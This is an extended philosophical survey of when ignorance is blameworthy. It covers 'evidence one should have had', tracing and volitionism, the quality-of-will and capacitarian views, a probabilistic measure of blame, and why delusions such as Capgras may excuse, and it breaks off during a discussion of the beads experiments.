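Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, examines a principle Goldberg uses: a person's belief can be no more justified than it is on the evidence she has, and no more justified than it would be if she added the evidence she should have had. Suppose the doctor's own evidence makes it 95 per cent probable that the drug is safe, and adding the studies would lower this to 10 per cent. If we measure justification by probability, the principle limits hers to 10 per cent, although she has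 never seen the studies. Benton finds this strange because we would expect her justification to fall when she reads them, but on Goldberg's principle it has already fallen. Goldberg could reply that it falls partly before she reads them and partly when she does, but he would then have to explain how far it falls each time.

Benton also doubts that other people's expectations affect justification in the way Goldberg claims. In one of his cases, a teacher miscounts her class but correctly infers that she has enough handouts, because she has plenty to spare. She seems to know that there are enough. Yet people who rely on her inference would expect her to have known how many students there were, so Goldberg's account seems to imply that her conclusion is less justified than it is.

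In another of Benton's cases, someone flatly asserts something false. It is fair to tell her "you should have known", because people who assert things ought to know them. But nobody can know a falsehood, and there may have been no better evidence for her to find. One might say her mistake was to speak so confidently. "You should have known" therefore sometimes criticises a person for acting without knowledge, and she could have avoided the criticism by saying nothing.

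Benton's third objection is that a reasonable expectation need not create an obligation. If a professor has always returned her referee reports within a week, editors will reasonably expect the next one within a week too, but she breaks no rule if it takes her ten days. Goldberg agrees that not every expectation counts, as the example of the slow football player shows, but Benton thinks Goldberg still needs to explain what turns an expectation into a demand.

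His deepest worry is circularity. Suppose you are in the pub with Blake and have an unread text message saying that he is in the park. Even if you should have read it, you still know that Blake is in the pub, and the message would only show that its sender was mistaken. If you had only a note from Blake saying that he was on his way to the pub, the same message might well undermine your belief that he is there. Whether unseen evidence counts against a belief can therefore depend on whether the believer already has knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use normative defeat to explain what knowledge is. This doesn't help the doctor, though, because her belief that the drug was safe was false and so was never knowledge.

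Matheson offers evidentialists a way to admit that Jackie's belief is flawed without giving up their theory. He calls a belief *robustly justified* if it fits the person's evidence and she has gathered evidence on the question responsibly. Jackie's belief is justified but not robustly justified. Evidentialism is only a theory of the kind of justification that knowledge requires, so it allows that beliefs can be good or bad in other ways.

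Matheson thinks this handles several cases better than normative defeat does. In one, a lawyer named Lenny believes, on the evidence he has, that his clients are liable. If he had studied the law as they expect him to, he would have found overwhelming evidence that they are not. They leave a message at his office dismissing him, then ring back and tell the receptionist to ignore it. On Goldberg's account, Lenny's belief becomes justified when they dismiss him and unjustified again when they change their minds, though he knows about neither call. Matheson reasonably finds this hard to accept.

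In another case, two economists, Pat and Kat, are each assigned to find out whether a tax plan will add to the deficit. Kat works on it for a month. Pat watches the World Cup, overhears Kat say in a bar that the plan will add to the deficit, and believes her. Both now know the answer, and careful research would have turned up nothing against it, so nothing defeats Pat's belief. Something is still wrong with how Pat formed her belief, and the notion of robust justification can explain what. The case resembles Clifford's story of the careless shipowner whose ship comes home safely.

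Matheson has the stronger argument about the word "justified". But his definition requires a person to have gathered evidence responsibly and doesn't specify how much they must gather. Goldberg's answer is that it depends on what others may legitimately expect. An evidentialist could accept his answer as an account of responsible inquiry and still reject normative defeat.

### When the expectations are bad

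Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, objects that people might expect the wrong things. The objection targets Goldberg's broader theory, in which social expectations explain epistemic norms. On that theory, people need to rely on one another's beliefs to share information and act together. For example, two people can't sensibly try to move a sofa if neither can trust the other to know where it is. Their cooperation makes sense only if each is entitled to expect the other to form beliefs reliably and coherently, and Goldberg derives the norms of belief from these expectations.

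Simion imagines a society that shares information about most things but not about sexual assault. Nobody there expects others to take victims seriously, so on Goldberg's theory a person who ignores victims' testimony has not believed badly. If the society also has a practice of actively distrusting victims, its members may even seem to have a standing reason to dismiss them. Simion thinks it absurd that making a society more sexist could make victims' testimony weaker evidence.

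Goldberg could reply that victims' testimony is in fact reliable. Simion answers that, on Goldberg's theory, reliability alone doesn't create an expectation, because the expectation must also help people cooperate. Everyone could even have a practical interest in keeping up a terrible practice, for example if anyone who abandoned it would be severely punished.

The same problem arises for the doctor. Suppose every doctor in the country stopped reading journals, and patients gradually stopped expecting them to. It would be strange if her ignorance then stopped being a failing, since the studies would be just as easy to find and just as many patients would die. Goldberg can partly answer this objection in *Should have known*, because he requires the expectations to be legitimate and counts general moral and epistemic standards as a separate source of them. But then those standards seem to explain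 why she should have known, and her patients' actual expectations matter much less.

Simion also objects that social expectations don't distinguish between different kinds of failure. She describes two detectives sent to a crime scene. Greg glances around, misses the evidence and concludes that nothing points to the butler. Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive evidence that the butler did it, but the butler is his close friend, and Dave doesn't believe he did it. Both detectives let down the people who rely on them, but only Dave has failed to respond to evidence he was aware of.

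She also doesn't think that Feldman can treat such failures as purely moral. Her counterexample is Mary, whose husband works later and later, comes home smelling of floral perfume, and keeps having coffee in town with his colleague Alice. Mary is glad that his career is going well, compliments his taste in fragrance, and never asks herself whether he is having an affair. Many philosophers think that people owe extra trust to those they love, so Mary may be morally admirable, but she is not justified in believing that he is faithful. The example is a stronger objection to Feldman's moral explanation than to evidentialism itself, because Mary already has the evidence and an evidentialist can say that her belief doesn't fit it.

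### Evidence one is in a position to know

Simion's own theory defines evidence without reference to other people's expectations. In *Resistance to Evidence*, she says that evidence for a claim consists of facts that a person is *in a position to know* and that raise the probability of the claim for her. Simion calls these facts *knowledge indicators*. A person can have such evidence without taking it in. If Mary is in a position to know that her husband smells of someone else's perfume, that fact is evidence for her even if she never thinks about it.

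Simion calls the failure to take up such facts *resisting* evidence and regards it as a malfunction. According to *Resistance to Evidence as Epistemic Malfunction*, a later chapter, the epistemic function of our cognitive systems is to generate knowledge, and epistemic norms follow from that function. Lungs that don't take in the oxygen around them are malfunctioning whatever anyone expects of them, and so is a mind that doesn't take in readily available facts. So victims' testimony can be evidence even in a society where no one listens to it.

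The theory's main difficulty is determining how far "in a position to know" extends. It clearly covers what is directly in front of Mary. The doctor, however, would have to find and read the right journal article. If the journals are on her desk, she is perhaps already in a position to know what they contain. If she would have to order them from a library, it is more natural to say that she could have put herself in that position. Simion distinguishes responding well to available evidence from inquiring responsibly, and the doctor's failure seems to be mainly a failure of inquiry.

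A malfunction is also not necessarily a fault. "Malfunction" describes the deluded husband at least as well as it does Dave, but it doesn't follow that the husband is to blame.

Other philosophers doubt that people must always believe what their evidence supports. *Against evidential minimalism* argues that someone can have strong evidence for a claim, not believe it, and be open to no criticism. This is plausible for trivial matters, but much less so for a doctor who has read the studies on a drug and still has no opinion about it. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* points out that suspending judgement about well-established findings, such as the safety of vaccines, needs justification just as belief does.

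### Duties to gather evidence

Flores and Woodard argue that people have epistemic duties to gather evidence, in addition to any moral or practical ones. They think evidentialists can still claim that beliefs should fit the evidence, and are mistaken only if they add that there are no other epistemic norms.

Part of the argument is that having evidence and being able to get it differ less than the narrow view suggests. People are often wrong about their own minds, so they don't always know what evidence they have, and they often do know that they could get more by checking a second source. Feldman and Conee themselves concede that what counts as evidence a person "has" varies considerably and that no single definition is uniquely correct. Gathering evidence is also not always more active than responding to it. Drawing conclusions from a large body of information can be hard work, and gathering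 evidence sometimes takes no more than keeping one's eyes open.

Flores and Woodard also appeal to how people criticise one another. Claire gets all her nutrition news from a single website, Guup, which promotes fad diets. She believes its advice to put coconut oil in her coffee and sees no need to check. The advice happens to have scientific support, but Guup gives no good evidence for it. Gabe tells you there are 10 per cent fewer jobs in finance this year, and you later discover he read this in an old magazine in a waiting room. Once we know how they came by these beliefs, we trust Claire less about nutrition and Gabe less in general. Flores and Woodard take this loss of trust as a sign that someone has broken an epistemic norm.

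That is the weaker part of their case, because it faces Heil's objection about the senile mother. Flores and Woodard partly anticipate this by counting a loss of trust as criticism only when it comes with a judgement that the person is blameworthy or has damaged the relationship. But then the judgement, more than the loss of trust, makes the response a criticism. The argument that there is no sharp line between having evidence and being able to get it doesn't depend on this part of their case.

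A duty to gather evidence could easily become absurd, because there is always more to find. Flores and Woodard reply that other demands can override the duty, and that there may be many acceptable ways to fulfil it, as with a duty to give to charity. Limited time and attention may also count against looking further. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that avoiding mental clutter can be a good reason for people with limited minds not to pursue more evidence.

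In the doctor's case, availability seems to be a matter of degree. She should certainly have known about a warning printed on the drug's packet, and surely also about a series of studies in the leading journals of her field. It is harder to fault her for missing a single case report in a journal she had never heard of, even if a lucky search would have found it in a minute. Whether she should have had the evidence depends on how easily she could have found it, what reason she had to look and how much was at stake. She could easily have found the studies in the leading journals, and the stakes were high. She also had good reason to look, unless her colleague's assurance gave her less.

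### Measuring blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2018) propose a way to put numbers on such cases. They begin with a *degree of responsibility*, which measures how close an outcome came to depending on a particular action. If N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action became decisive, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In an election that someone wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before one person's vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. An action that isn't a cause of the outcome gets 0.

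This takes no account of what the person knew, so they define a separate *degree of blame*. List the situations that the agent considers possible before acting, work out her degree of responsibility in each, and take the average, weighted by how probable she thinks each situation is:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none knows who has which. The man with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

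Chockler and Halpern apply this to a doctor much like the one above, but they don't give detailed figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the drug kills either everyone with high blood pressure or nobody, and nothing else could kill the patient. The doctor's degree of responsibility is then 1 if the drug is dangerous and the patient has high blood pressure, and 0 otherwise. Before prescribing the drug, she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is dangerous. She hasn't checked the patient's blood pressure, but she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is high, whether or not the drug is dangerous. Her degree of blame is 0.01 × 0.30 × 1, or 0.003.

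The second calculation uses the probabilities she should have had. If she had read the studies, she would have been 95 per cent sure of the danger, so she would have checked the patient's blood pressure and found that it was high. Her degree of blame is now 0.95 × 1 × 1, or 0.95. This is more than three hundred times the earlier figure, although her action and its result are the same in both calculations.

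| What we take her to know | Chance that the drug is dangerous | Chance of high blood pressure | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she actually knew | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| What the studies would have told her | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| The studies and the blood pressure test | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

The middle row shows that if she should have read the studies but had no duty to test this patient, her degree of blame is less than a third of what it would otherwise be. Chockler and Halpern imagine a lawyer arguing that she should have done both, because the medical literature documents the danger well and anyone who knew about it would have checked. We can't use the formula to settle whether the lawyer is right, because we have to decide what evidence she should have had before we can apply it. To decide that, we need something like the theories of Goldberg, Simion, or Flores and Woodard.

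Her actual beliefs can't be the basis for a charge of carelessness, because if she had never considered that the drug might be dangerous, her degree of blame would be 0. The shipowner, who talked himself out of his doubts, would score close to 0, and he would score lower the more successfully he deceived himself. Chockler and Halpern think actual beliefs matter for judging what someone intended.

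Their measure deliberately leaves out a person's intentions and the other actions they could have taken, so it doesn't capture moral blame. A doctor who gives a patient a risky drug because every other treatment is worse can have a high degree of blame by this measure without having done anything wrong.

They also consider the probabilities the doctor would assign after the patient's death. She would then think the drug much more likely to be dangerous, so her degree of blame would rise. Some legal theories have treated this later state of mind as relevant. But it is a poor guide to what she should have known, because her new evidence includes the death itself, which anyone judging her in hindsight also knows about.

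## Must blameworthy ignorance start with a knowing mistake?

The doctor who stopped reading medical journals thought she was helping her patient when she wrote the prescription. If she is to blame for his death, it is because she failed to read the journals in the five years before it. People often explain blame for a mistake made in ignorance by pointing to an earlier failing that caused the ignorance. Philosophers call this *tracing*, and they call the earlier failing, which can be an omission like the doctor's, a *benighting act*, a term from Holly Smith (1983).

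Zimmerman (1997), in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance*, and Gideon Rosen (2004) argued that anyone who applies tracing consistently must give up a great deal of ordinary blame, because the earlier failing that blame is traced to must be a knowing one. Philosophers who accept this argument, such as Neil Levy, are called *volitionists*.

### The regress argument

In the earlier example, John pressed a wall button that started the treadmill Mary was standing on, and she broke an arm. Suppose that he works at the gym and took the button for a light switch. On his first day his manager gave him a manual explaining the controls, and he threw it away unread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to set out the argument:

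1. John didn't know that he was starting a treadmill. His ignorance excuses him unless he is to blame for it.
2. People can't simply choose their beliefs, so he can be to blame for his ignorance only through some earlier act or omission that caused it. Throwing away the manual is the obvious candidate.
3. He is to blame for throwing it away only if he knew at the time that this was wrong, or if he is to blame for not knowing.
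4. If he didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier benighting act, and the same condition applies to that one. The search can end in blame only at something he did while knowing that it was wrong.

Suppose John stood over the bin thinking he ought to read the manual because someone could get hurt, but threw it away because he wanted to go home. He is to blame, and the search for an earlier fault ends there, because he acted against his own better judgement. Peels also requires this kind of act, known as akrasia. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act".

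Suppose that John thought gym equipment needed no explaining. He didn't know that he had a duty to read the manual, so we have to ask why not. Perhaps he had skipped his manager's talk on the importance of reading it. But if he skipped the talk because he expected to learn nothing from it, he was ignorant then too. We could trace his ignorance back to his schooldays without finding a moment when he knowingly did wrong. In that case, the volitionists say, he is not to blame for what happened to Mary's arm.

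They don't claim that a person neglects a duty whenever he could have found out the truth. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) describes a walker who strays onto private land. The walker could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence requires only that he watch for signs. If he watched carefully and still missed them, he isn't to blame for trespassing. John did neglect a duty, but the volitionists hold that he is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he was neglecting it. In the strictest version of their view, he must be thinking of this as he lets go of the manual. Zimmerman also requires him to foresee that he will probably end up ignorant.

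Even in the version where John knew better, he may not be fully to blame for the broken arm. Smith distinguishes three positions on this. On the conservative position, blameworthy ignorance is no excuse, so John is to blame for the broken arm as well as for throwing away the manual. On the liberal position, he is to blame only for throwing away the manual. On the moderate position, his ignorance partly excuses what he did later. Rosen accepts the conservative position for the sake of argument. This makes his conclusion more striking, because he grants his opponents as much blame as they could want once they find a knowing fault.

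### How much blame would survive?

The volitionists think that the doctor is to blame if she looked at the pile of journals each month, thought that she was failing her patients and went to play tennis instead of reading them, but probably not if she merely got out of the habit of reading them. Zimmerman and Levy think that cases of the first kind are rare. Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* quotes Zimmerman as saying that we would have to "cut back fairly drastically" on blaming people for ignorance.

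Rosen himself draws a slightly different conclusion, that we can never be confident that anyone acted akratically, because ordinary weakness of will looks so similar. A weak-willed person decides he ought to do something, loses confidence in that judgement when the time comes, and persuades himself that the alternative is just as reasonable. If this happened to John on his way to the bin, he didn't know he was doing wrong when he threw the manual away.

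FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, thinks Rosen exaggerates how hard it is to detect akrasia. He knows perfectly well, while eating his third helping of chocolate ice cream in a week, that he shouldn't be eating it. People often feel guilty as they act, and sometimes they admit afterwards that they knew better. Someone who hides his corner-cutting usually knows he shouldn't be doing it. This is a good answer to Rosen's doubts, but it doesn't show that akrasia is common enough to account for all the ignorance we blame people for, so the version of the argument that Zimmerman and Levy defend is the more serious threat.

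The threat is greater because volitionists apply the argument to ignorance of right and wrong as well as of facts. In notes from 1999, Rosen describes an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons to go to college but does nothing comparable for his daughters. He was brought up to think this fair, and everyone he takes seriously agrees. Rosen says the father wrongs his daughters and ought to apologise once he sees this, but isn't to blame, because he would have needed exceptional moral insight to see any reason to act differently.

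In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Rosen tentatively extends the argument to ignorance of what one has most reason to do. A thief who knows that stealing is morally wrong, but believes that his own needs matter more, is then ignorant in the relevant sense. Almost everyone who rationalises what he does would have at least a possible excuse. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman calls his own view "pretty radical". Most philosophers find the conclusion so hard to believe that they conclude one of the premises is false.

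The most cautious of them keep the awareness requirement but relax it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Ishtiyaque Haji in which Tara drinks a third gin and tonic. She believes that getting drunk is wrong, but the belief doesn't come to mind as she drinks. It seems odd to excuse her for that reason, since people could then avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. Levy has replied that people can't deliberately reason from a belief they are unaware of, so it isn't reasonable to expect Tara to stop. Alexander Guerrero relaxes the requirement differently, because he thinks it can be enough to suspect that what one is doing may be wrong. Either change would let us blame John if he had an uneasy feeling about the manual, but not if he was entirely confident.

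### What could others reasonably expect of him?

FitzPatrick's reply does apply to the confident John. He accepts that people who act in ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance, but he denies that the act that left them ignorant must have been a knowing mistake. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his treatment of poor families is aggressive but permissible. Potter has lived for years in the same town as people who disagree with him, and he is clever enough to follow their arguments, but he dismisses them as naive because he is arrogant and complacent.

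FitzPatrick holds that a person's ignorance is blameworthy if two conditions hold. First, given his abilities and social surroundings, he could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have prevented or corrected it. Second, he failed to do so through akrasia or through the blameworthy exercise of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or dogmatism. Potter meets both conditions, even if he has never suspected that he was in the wrong.

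Levy answers that we can't reasonably expect this of Potter. We can fairly expect a person to do only what he could decide to do by reasoning from what he already believes, and Potter believes his critics are fools. He doesn't see his vices as vices, so nothing he believes gives him a reason to correct them. If he did start listening to his critics, it would be by luck.

FitzPatrick's description of Potter contains part of a response. In business, Potter would never rely on a single firm of analysts with an interest in the answer. He therefore knows why it is dangerous to listen only to people who share his interests, and needs only to apply this to his moral beliefs. FitzPatrick concedes that if Potter had no idea that beliefs need checking, we might have to look further into his past, as Rosen says. Because Potter does know this from business, it is much more reasonable to expect him to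 check his moral beliefs than Levy allows, though he might sincerely think that morality is nothing like interest rates. The same response applies more easily to the confident John, who would surely have wanted to read the instructions before using an unfamiliar power tool at home.

### Bad attitudes without bad conscience

Suppose instead that John knew what the button did and wanted Mary to fall. He grew up in a society where nearly everyone thinks it is acceptable for a man to hurt a woman who threatens his manhood, and he has never questioned this view. The volitionists excuse him unless his moral ignorance traces back to something he knowingly did wrong.

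Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, observes that the volitionists' conclusion, though stated in terms of akrasia, is mainly about moral ignorance. She and other philosophers develop Strawson's idea that blame responds to a person's *quality of will*, meaning how much regard he shows for other people. An ancient slaveholder who beats her slave plainly shows no regard for his interests, even if she has never wondered whether slavery is wrong. On this view, the violent John is to blame because of the contempt he showed in hurting Mary, and we needn't look for an earlier benighting act. Harman therefore denies that moral ignorance excuses at all, even when the person couldn't help it. She adds that a person can be directly to blame for a moral belief, since the belief may itself show too little concern for others.

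Rosen accepts that the slaveholder lacks regard for her slave, but thinks it unfair to blame someone who, through no fault of her own, sees no compelling moral reason to act otherwise. Matthew Talbert, who agrees with Harman, sees nothing unfair in blaming someone who has knowingly and deliberately hurt us, even if we couldn't have expected him to know that doing so was wrong.

The two sides disagree sharply about Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wrongfully stealing from Jim's owner. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity without realising it. Zimmerman thinks Huck is to blame because he did what he believed was wrong. Few readers of the novel will agree with Zimmerman. But the case doesn't refute the volitionists' main claim, since Rosen could say that blame requires knowingly doing wrong and still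 deny that Huck did anything wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what blame involves. If blaming someone means thinking he deserves harsh treatment, it matters whether he had a fair chance to do better. If blame is mainly a response to contempt, that chance matters much less. In Rosen's example, the father's daughters could reasonably resent how little he cared about their education, but it is much harder to say that he deserves to suffer for it.

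### Honest lapses

None of this explains why we blame people who forget. In an example by George Sher, Alessandra leaves the family dog in the back of her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. The pickup usually takes a few minutes, but this time she spends hours sorting out a dispute about a punishment. When she gets back, the dog is unconscious. She is fond of the dog, she had no reason to expect a delay, and she didn't knowingly neglect any precaution. Most people would still say she should have remembered.

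Sher thinks Alessandra is directly to blame for leaving the dog. On his account, a person can be responsible for a wrong she was unaware of if she should have been aware of it, given her evidence and abilities, and if her unawareness came from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is. Alessandra forgot the dog because she cares a great deal about her children and conflict makes her anxious. These aren't faults, but they are part of her, so Sher thinks we are responding to the whole person when we blame her. He therefore rejects the volitionists' first step and the assumption that responsibility always requires control.

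Levy replies that being the source of a lapse may be necessary for blame, but it isn't what we blame people for, because the lapse doesn't show how much they care. This seems right. Sher counts the speed of a person's inferences, and even the brain mechanisms behind her thoughts, among the things that make her who she is. If a slow thinker fails to see a danger in time, the failure comes from her, but we would need a further reason to blame her.

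In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy (who also publishes as Fernando Rudy-Hiller) agrees with the volitionists that responsibility requires control and that people are to blame for ignorant wrongdoing only if they are to blame for their ignorance. But he denies that ignorance is always outside a person's direct control. On his view, someone has the relevant control over remembering or noticing something if she has the necessary abilities and a fair opportunity to use them, even if she doesn't use them.

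Rudy applies this to a surgeon from Rosen's 2004 paper. She orders type B blood for a type A patient, not knowing his blood type because she forgot to check his chart, which a colleague had just updated. She didn't decide not to check, because it never occurred to her. The volitionist looks for an earlier fault that made her forget, and holds her blameless if there wasn't one. Rudy says she is directly to blame for forgetting, because she was able to remember and nothing prevented her.

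In another of Rudy's cases, Jill is baking for her son's birthday party. She rings the other parents to ask about allergies, and one father tells her that his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. Jill forgets this as soon as she hangs up. She puts nuts in the cake, and the girl goes into anaphylactic shock. Jill took a sensible precaution by ringing, and a person with a normal memory has no duty to put up a sign over the oven as well. She did nothing wrong before she forgot, but Rudy thinks she is to blame because she could have remembered.

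Rudy assumes that normal adults have such abilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. In the surgeon's case, the evidence could be a disease affecting her memory, a record of nearly always forgetting charts, or the fact that she was on her third twelve-hour shift in a row. Levy objects that people don't remember things at will. He thinks that when a normally reliable memory fails on one occasion, the failure is a matter of chance, which people can't reasonably be expected to control. Rudy would respond that remembering is an exercise of agency even though it isn't an intentional action, and that people can have obligations to remember.

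Rudy admits that he has no decisive argument against a volitionist who insists that control means knowing, intentional control. He writes for readers who wonder whether they can keep some of their ordinary judgements, and he shows that they can without giving up the link between blame and control. He also agrees that people who do wrong unknowingly are less to blame than those who do it knowingly. This makes his verdict on Jill easier to accept, because it is plausible that she deserves mild blame for forgetting the allergy, though it would be absurd to blame her as much as a poisoner.

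### Could he have seen it coming?

In 2005, Manuel Vargas raised a separate problem for anyone who relies on tracing. On the usual view, a person is responsible for a later outcome only if he could reasonably have foreseen it at the time of the earlier act. Vargas argues that this condition often isn't met. In his best-known example, which Timpe quotes at length, a middle manager named Jeff lays off long-standing employees in a rude and insensitive way. Jeff doesn't notice how he comes across, and blames other people when they react badly. At fifteen he had decided that girls preferred jerks, deliberately practised being one, and succeeded within a year. We want to blame Jeff for how he treats his employees, but tracing seems to lead back to that decision, and no fifteen-year-old in his position could have foreseen that he would one day humiliate people while dismissing them.

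According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that a person need only have been able to foresee the general kind of outcome. On their view, Jeff didn't have to foresee these dismissals if he could have foreseen that a jerk would treat people badly. Likewise, John didn't have to imagine Mary breaking her arm, because anyone who throws away the manual for exercise machines can foresee that somebody may get hurt. Zimmerman requires a belief about the specific kind of event, so on his view John might not be to blame for Mary's broken arm even if he knowingly threw away the manual.

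The reply works well for John, but it needs a limit on how general the foreseen outcome can be. In another of Vargas's cases, Paulina has known since childhood that she is afraid of reptiles with big teeth, and has never had therapy for it. Years later an alligator approaches her small son, she freezes, and he dies. She could probably have foreseen that her fear might one day cause some kind of harm. If that were enough to make her blameworthy, she would be to blame for her son's death, which is far too harsh.

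Jeff may not need such a long history. FitzPatrick points out that adults in an open society keep shaping their characters through their choices. Jeff has had years of seeing people react badly to him, and each time he has decided that the fault was theirs. Those decisions are benighting acts too, and by then he could easily have foreseen that he would go on hurting people.

### What is left of negligence?

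People usually call someone negligent if he fails to take proper care without realising it, and *reckless* if he realises that he is taking an unjustified risk. Volitionists can blame a reckless person, but they can blame a negligent one only if his negligence results from something he knowingly did wrong. The table below compares three ways John might have failed to read the manual. In each, he later mistakes the treadmill button for a light switch.

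| View | He knew he should read it but wanted to go home | He was sure he already knew all about gyms | He meant to read it and forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volitionism | To blame | Not to blame, unless a knowing fault led to his overconfidence | Not to blame, unless he knowingly neglected to guard against forgetting |
| Reasonable expectation (FitzPatrick) | To blame | To blame | Not to blame, unless a vice such as laziness explains it |
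| Quality of will (Harman) | To blame if he was aware of the danger to others | To blame if he was aware of the danger to others | Not to blame |
| Origination (Sher) | To blame | To blame | To blame if he should have remembered and his forgetting came from his own traits |
| Capacity (Rudy) | To blame | To blame | To blame if he had the ability and a fair opportunity to remember |

Harman's view still justifies a lot of blame for cruelty and prejudice but little for carelessness, because most quality-of-will theorists require a person to know the relevant facts about what he is doing. Angela Smith, an exception, thinks forgetting a friend's birthday can itself show that one doesn't care enough. If John forgot the manual because other people's safety didn't matter much to him, she could blame him too.

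The volitionists are least convincing on the cases in the middle column. The overconfident John knew that exercise machines can injure people and that manuals explain how to use them safely. He needed no new information to see that he should read this one, and only his confidence stopped him. It is hard to see why he should escape all blame because he never put these thoughts together, when a more conscientious man who did so and then gave in to temptation would be fully to blame. Clifford's agitators, who never investigated, are in much the same position.

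Forgetting is harder to judge. If John had simply left the manual in his bag, his manager could fairly say that he should have remembered it, and John would probably agree. But this criticism might be closer to the skill blame that Björnsson's chess player receives than to the guilt Clifford had in mind.

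## Why do delusions excuse, and do they always?

The overconfident John, who never read the manual, knew enough to see that he should read it. The husband who believes that a double has replaced his wife also has all the evidence he needs to know better. Yet most people would blame John a little and the husband not at all. The husband is ill, but illness alone is not an excuse. Asthma, for example, doesn't excuse a man for forgetting to renew his passport. If the husband has an excuse, it must come from how his illness affects his evidence or his ability to use it.

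The definition of a delusion doesn't settle why delusions excuse. The glossary of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, defines a delusion as a false belief about external reality that rests on incorrect inference. The person holds it firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary, and other members of his culture do not ordinarily share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reports several objections to this definition, including that "I have no bodily organs" is a delusion but not one about external reality. A delusion can even be true. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers thought that a delusion of jealousy was still a delusion if the patient's spouse was unfaithful, as sometimes happened because of the delusion. The DSM's 2013 edition, in its section on schizophrenia, describes delusions only as fixed beliefs that do not change in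 the light of conflicting evidence. But people normally blame someone for clinging to a belief against the evidence, so we need to know why the deluded person does it.

### A face that feels wrong

The husband has the *Capgras delusion*, the belief that an impostor has replaced a spouse or relative. A familiar face normally sets off an emotional response in the body. Brain damage has weakened this response in people with the delusion, so the husband sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife but doesn't feel familiar to him.

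The psychologist Brendan Maher thought that such an experience was enough to explain a delusion. On his *one-factor* theory, people with delusions reason about as well as anyone else, but from very strange experiences. If a man's wife suddenly feels like a stranger, an impostor would explain why. Maher thought people keep their delusions for the same reason scientists keep a theory until they have a better one. The husband's doctors may have no explanation that satisfies him.

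The main difficulty is that some people with the same kind of brain damage, and presumably the same experience, never come to believe in an impostor. *Two-factor* theorists such as Martin Davies and Max Coltheart conclude that those who do must also have a fault in how they form or evaluate beliefs. They disagree about what the fault is. The husband may be unable to reject an idea for being implausible, or he may draw conclusions from too little evidence. Or he may give too much weight to how well an idea explains his experience and too little to how likely it was beforehand.

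Some invented numbers show how much that last fault could matter. Suppose the odds that an impostor had replaced his wife were 1 to 10 million before he noticed the missing feeling, and that this feeling is a thousand times more likely to be missing with an impostor than with his wife. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 10,000, so he should still be almost certain that she is his wife. If he ignores how unlikely an impostor was and starts from even odds, the same evidence gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of an impostor.

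A one-factor theorist can reply that healthy people also vary in how they reason, so two patients with the same damage could reach different conclusions without either having a reasoning deficit. Some philosophers also think the husband's experience involves more than a missing feeling. On their view, the woman appears to him as an impostor, and he accepts what he seems to see, as people usually do.

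The two theories suggest different reasons not to blame the husband. If Maher is right, he is like someone deceived by a good liar, except that his own brain produced the misleading evidence. If he also has a fault in evaluating beliefs, he has lost a capacity and is exempt where his wife is concerned. The difference matters most after he has formed the belief, when a damaged capacity is a stronger excuse than misleading evidence. The evidence explains why he first suspected an impostor, but since then he has heard his wife's answers and his brother's assurances. If his reasoning is normal, we could criticise him as we would any stubborn person, unless the experience is so vivid and constant that it outweighs everything they tell him.

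It can be hard to tell whether someone has lost a capacity or cannot use it on one subject. Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *Monothematic delusion*, describes a patient, JK, who believed she was dead. When asked whether she could feel her heart beating, JK replied that a beating heart was no sign of life, since hers was beating and she was dead. She also recognised that other people would find this hard to believe. The philosopher Philip Gerrans concludes that JK's ability to reason was intact but that she failed to use it properly here, possibly because her experience was so distressing. Rudy holds that people are to blame for not using an ability only if they had a fair opportunity to use it, and if Gerrans is right, JK hardly had one.

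### Jumping to conclusions

Psychologists have often tested whether people with delusions reason differently, usually with jars of beads. One jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter hides both jars, shows the participant beads from one of them, one at a time, and asks which jar they come from. Participants can see as many beads as they like before deciding. Researchers call deciding after one or two beads *jumping to conclusions*.

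Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *The Ethics of Delusional Belief*, cite an early experiment, from 1988, in which people saw beads drawn from one of two jars and had to decide which jar it was. People with delusions decided after 2.2 beads on average, healthy people after 3.6, and psychiatric patients without delusions after 4.6. Deciding so quickly isn't obviously foolish. If the jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes it 85 per cent probable that the jar is the mostly red one, and a second raises this to 97 per cent.

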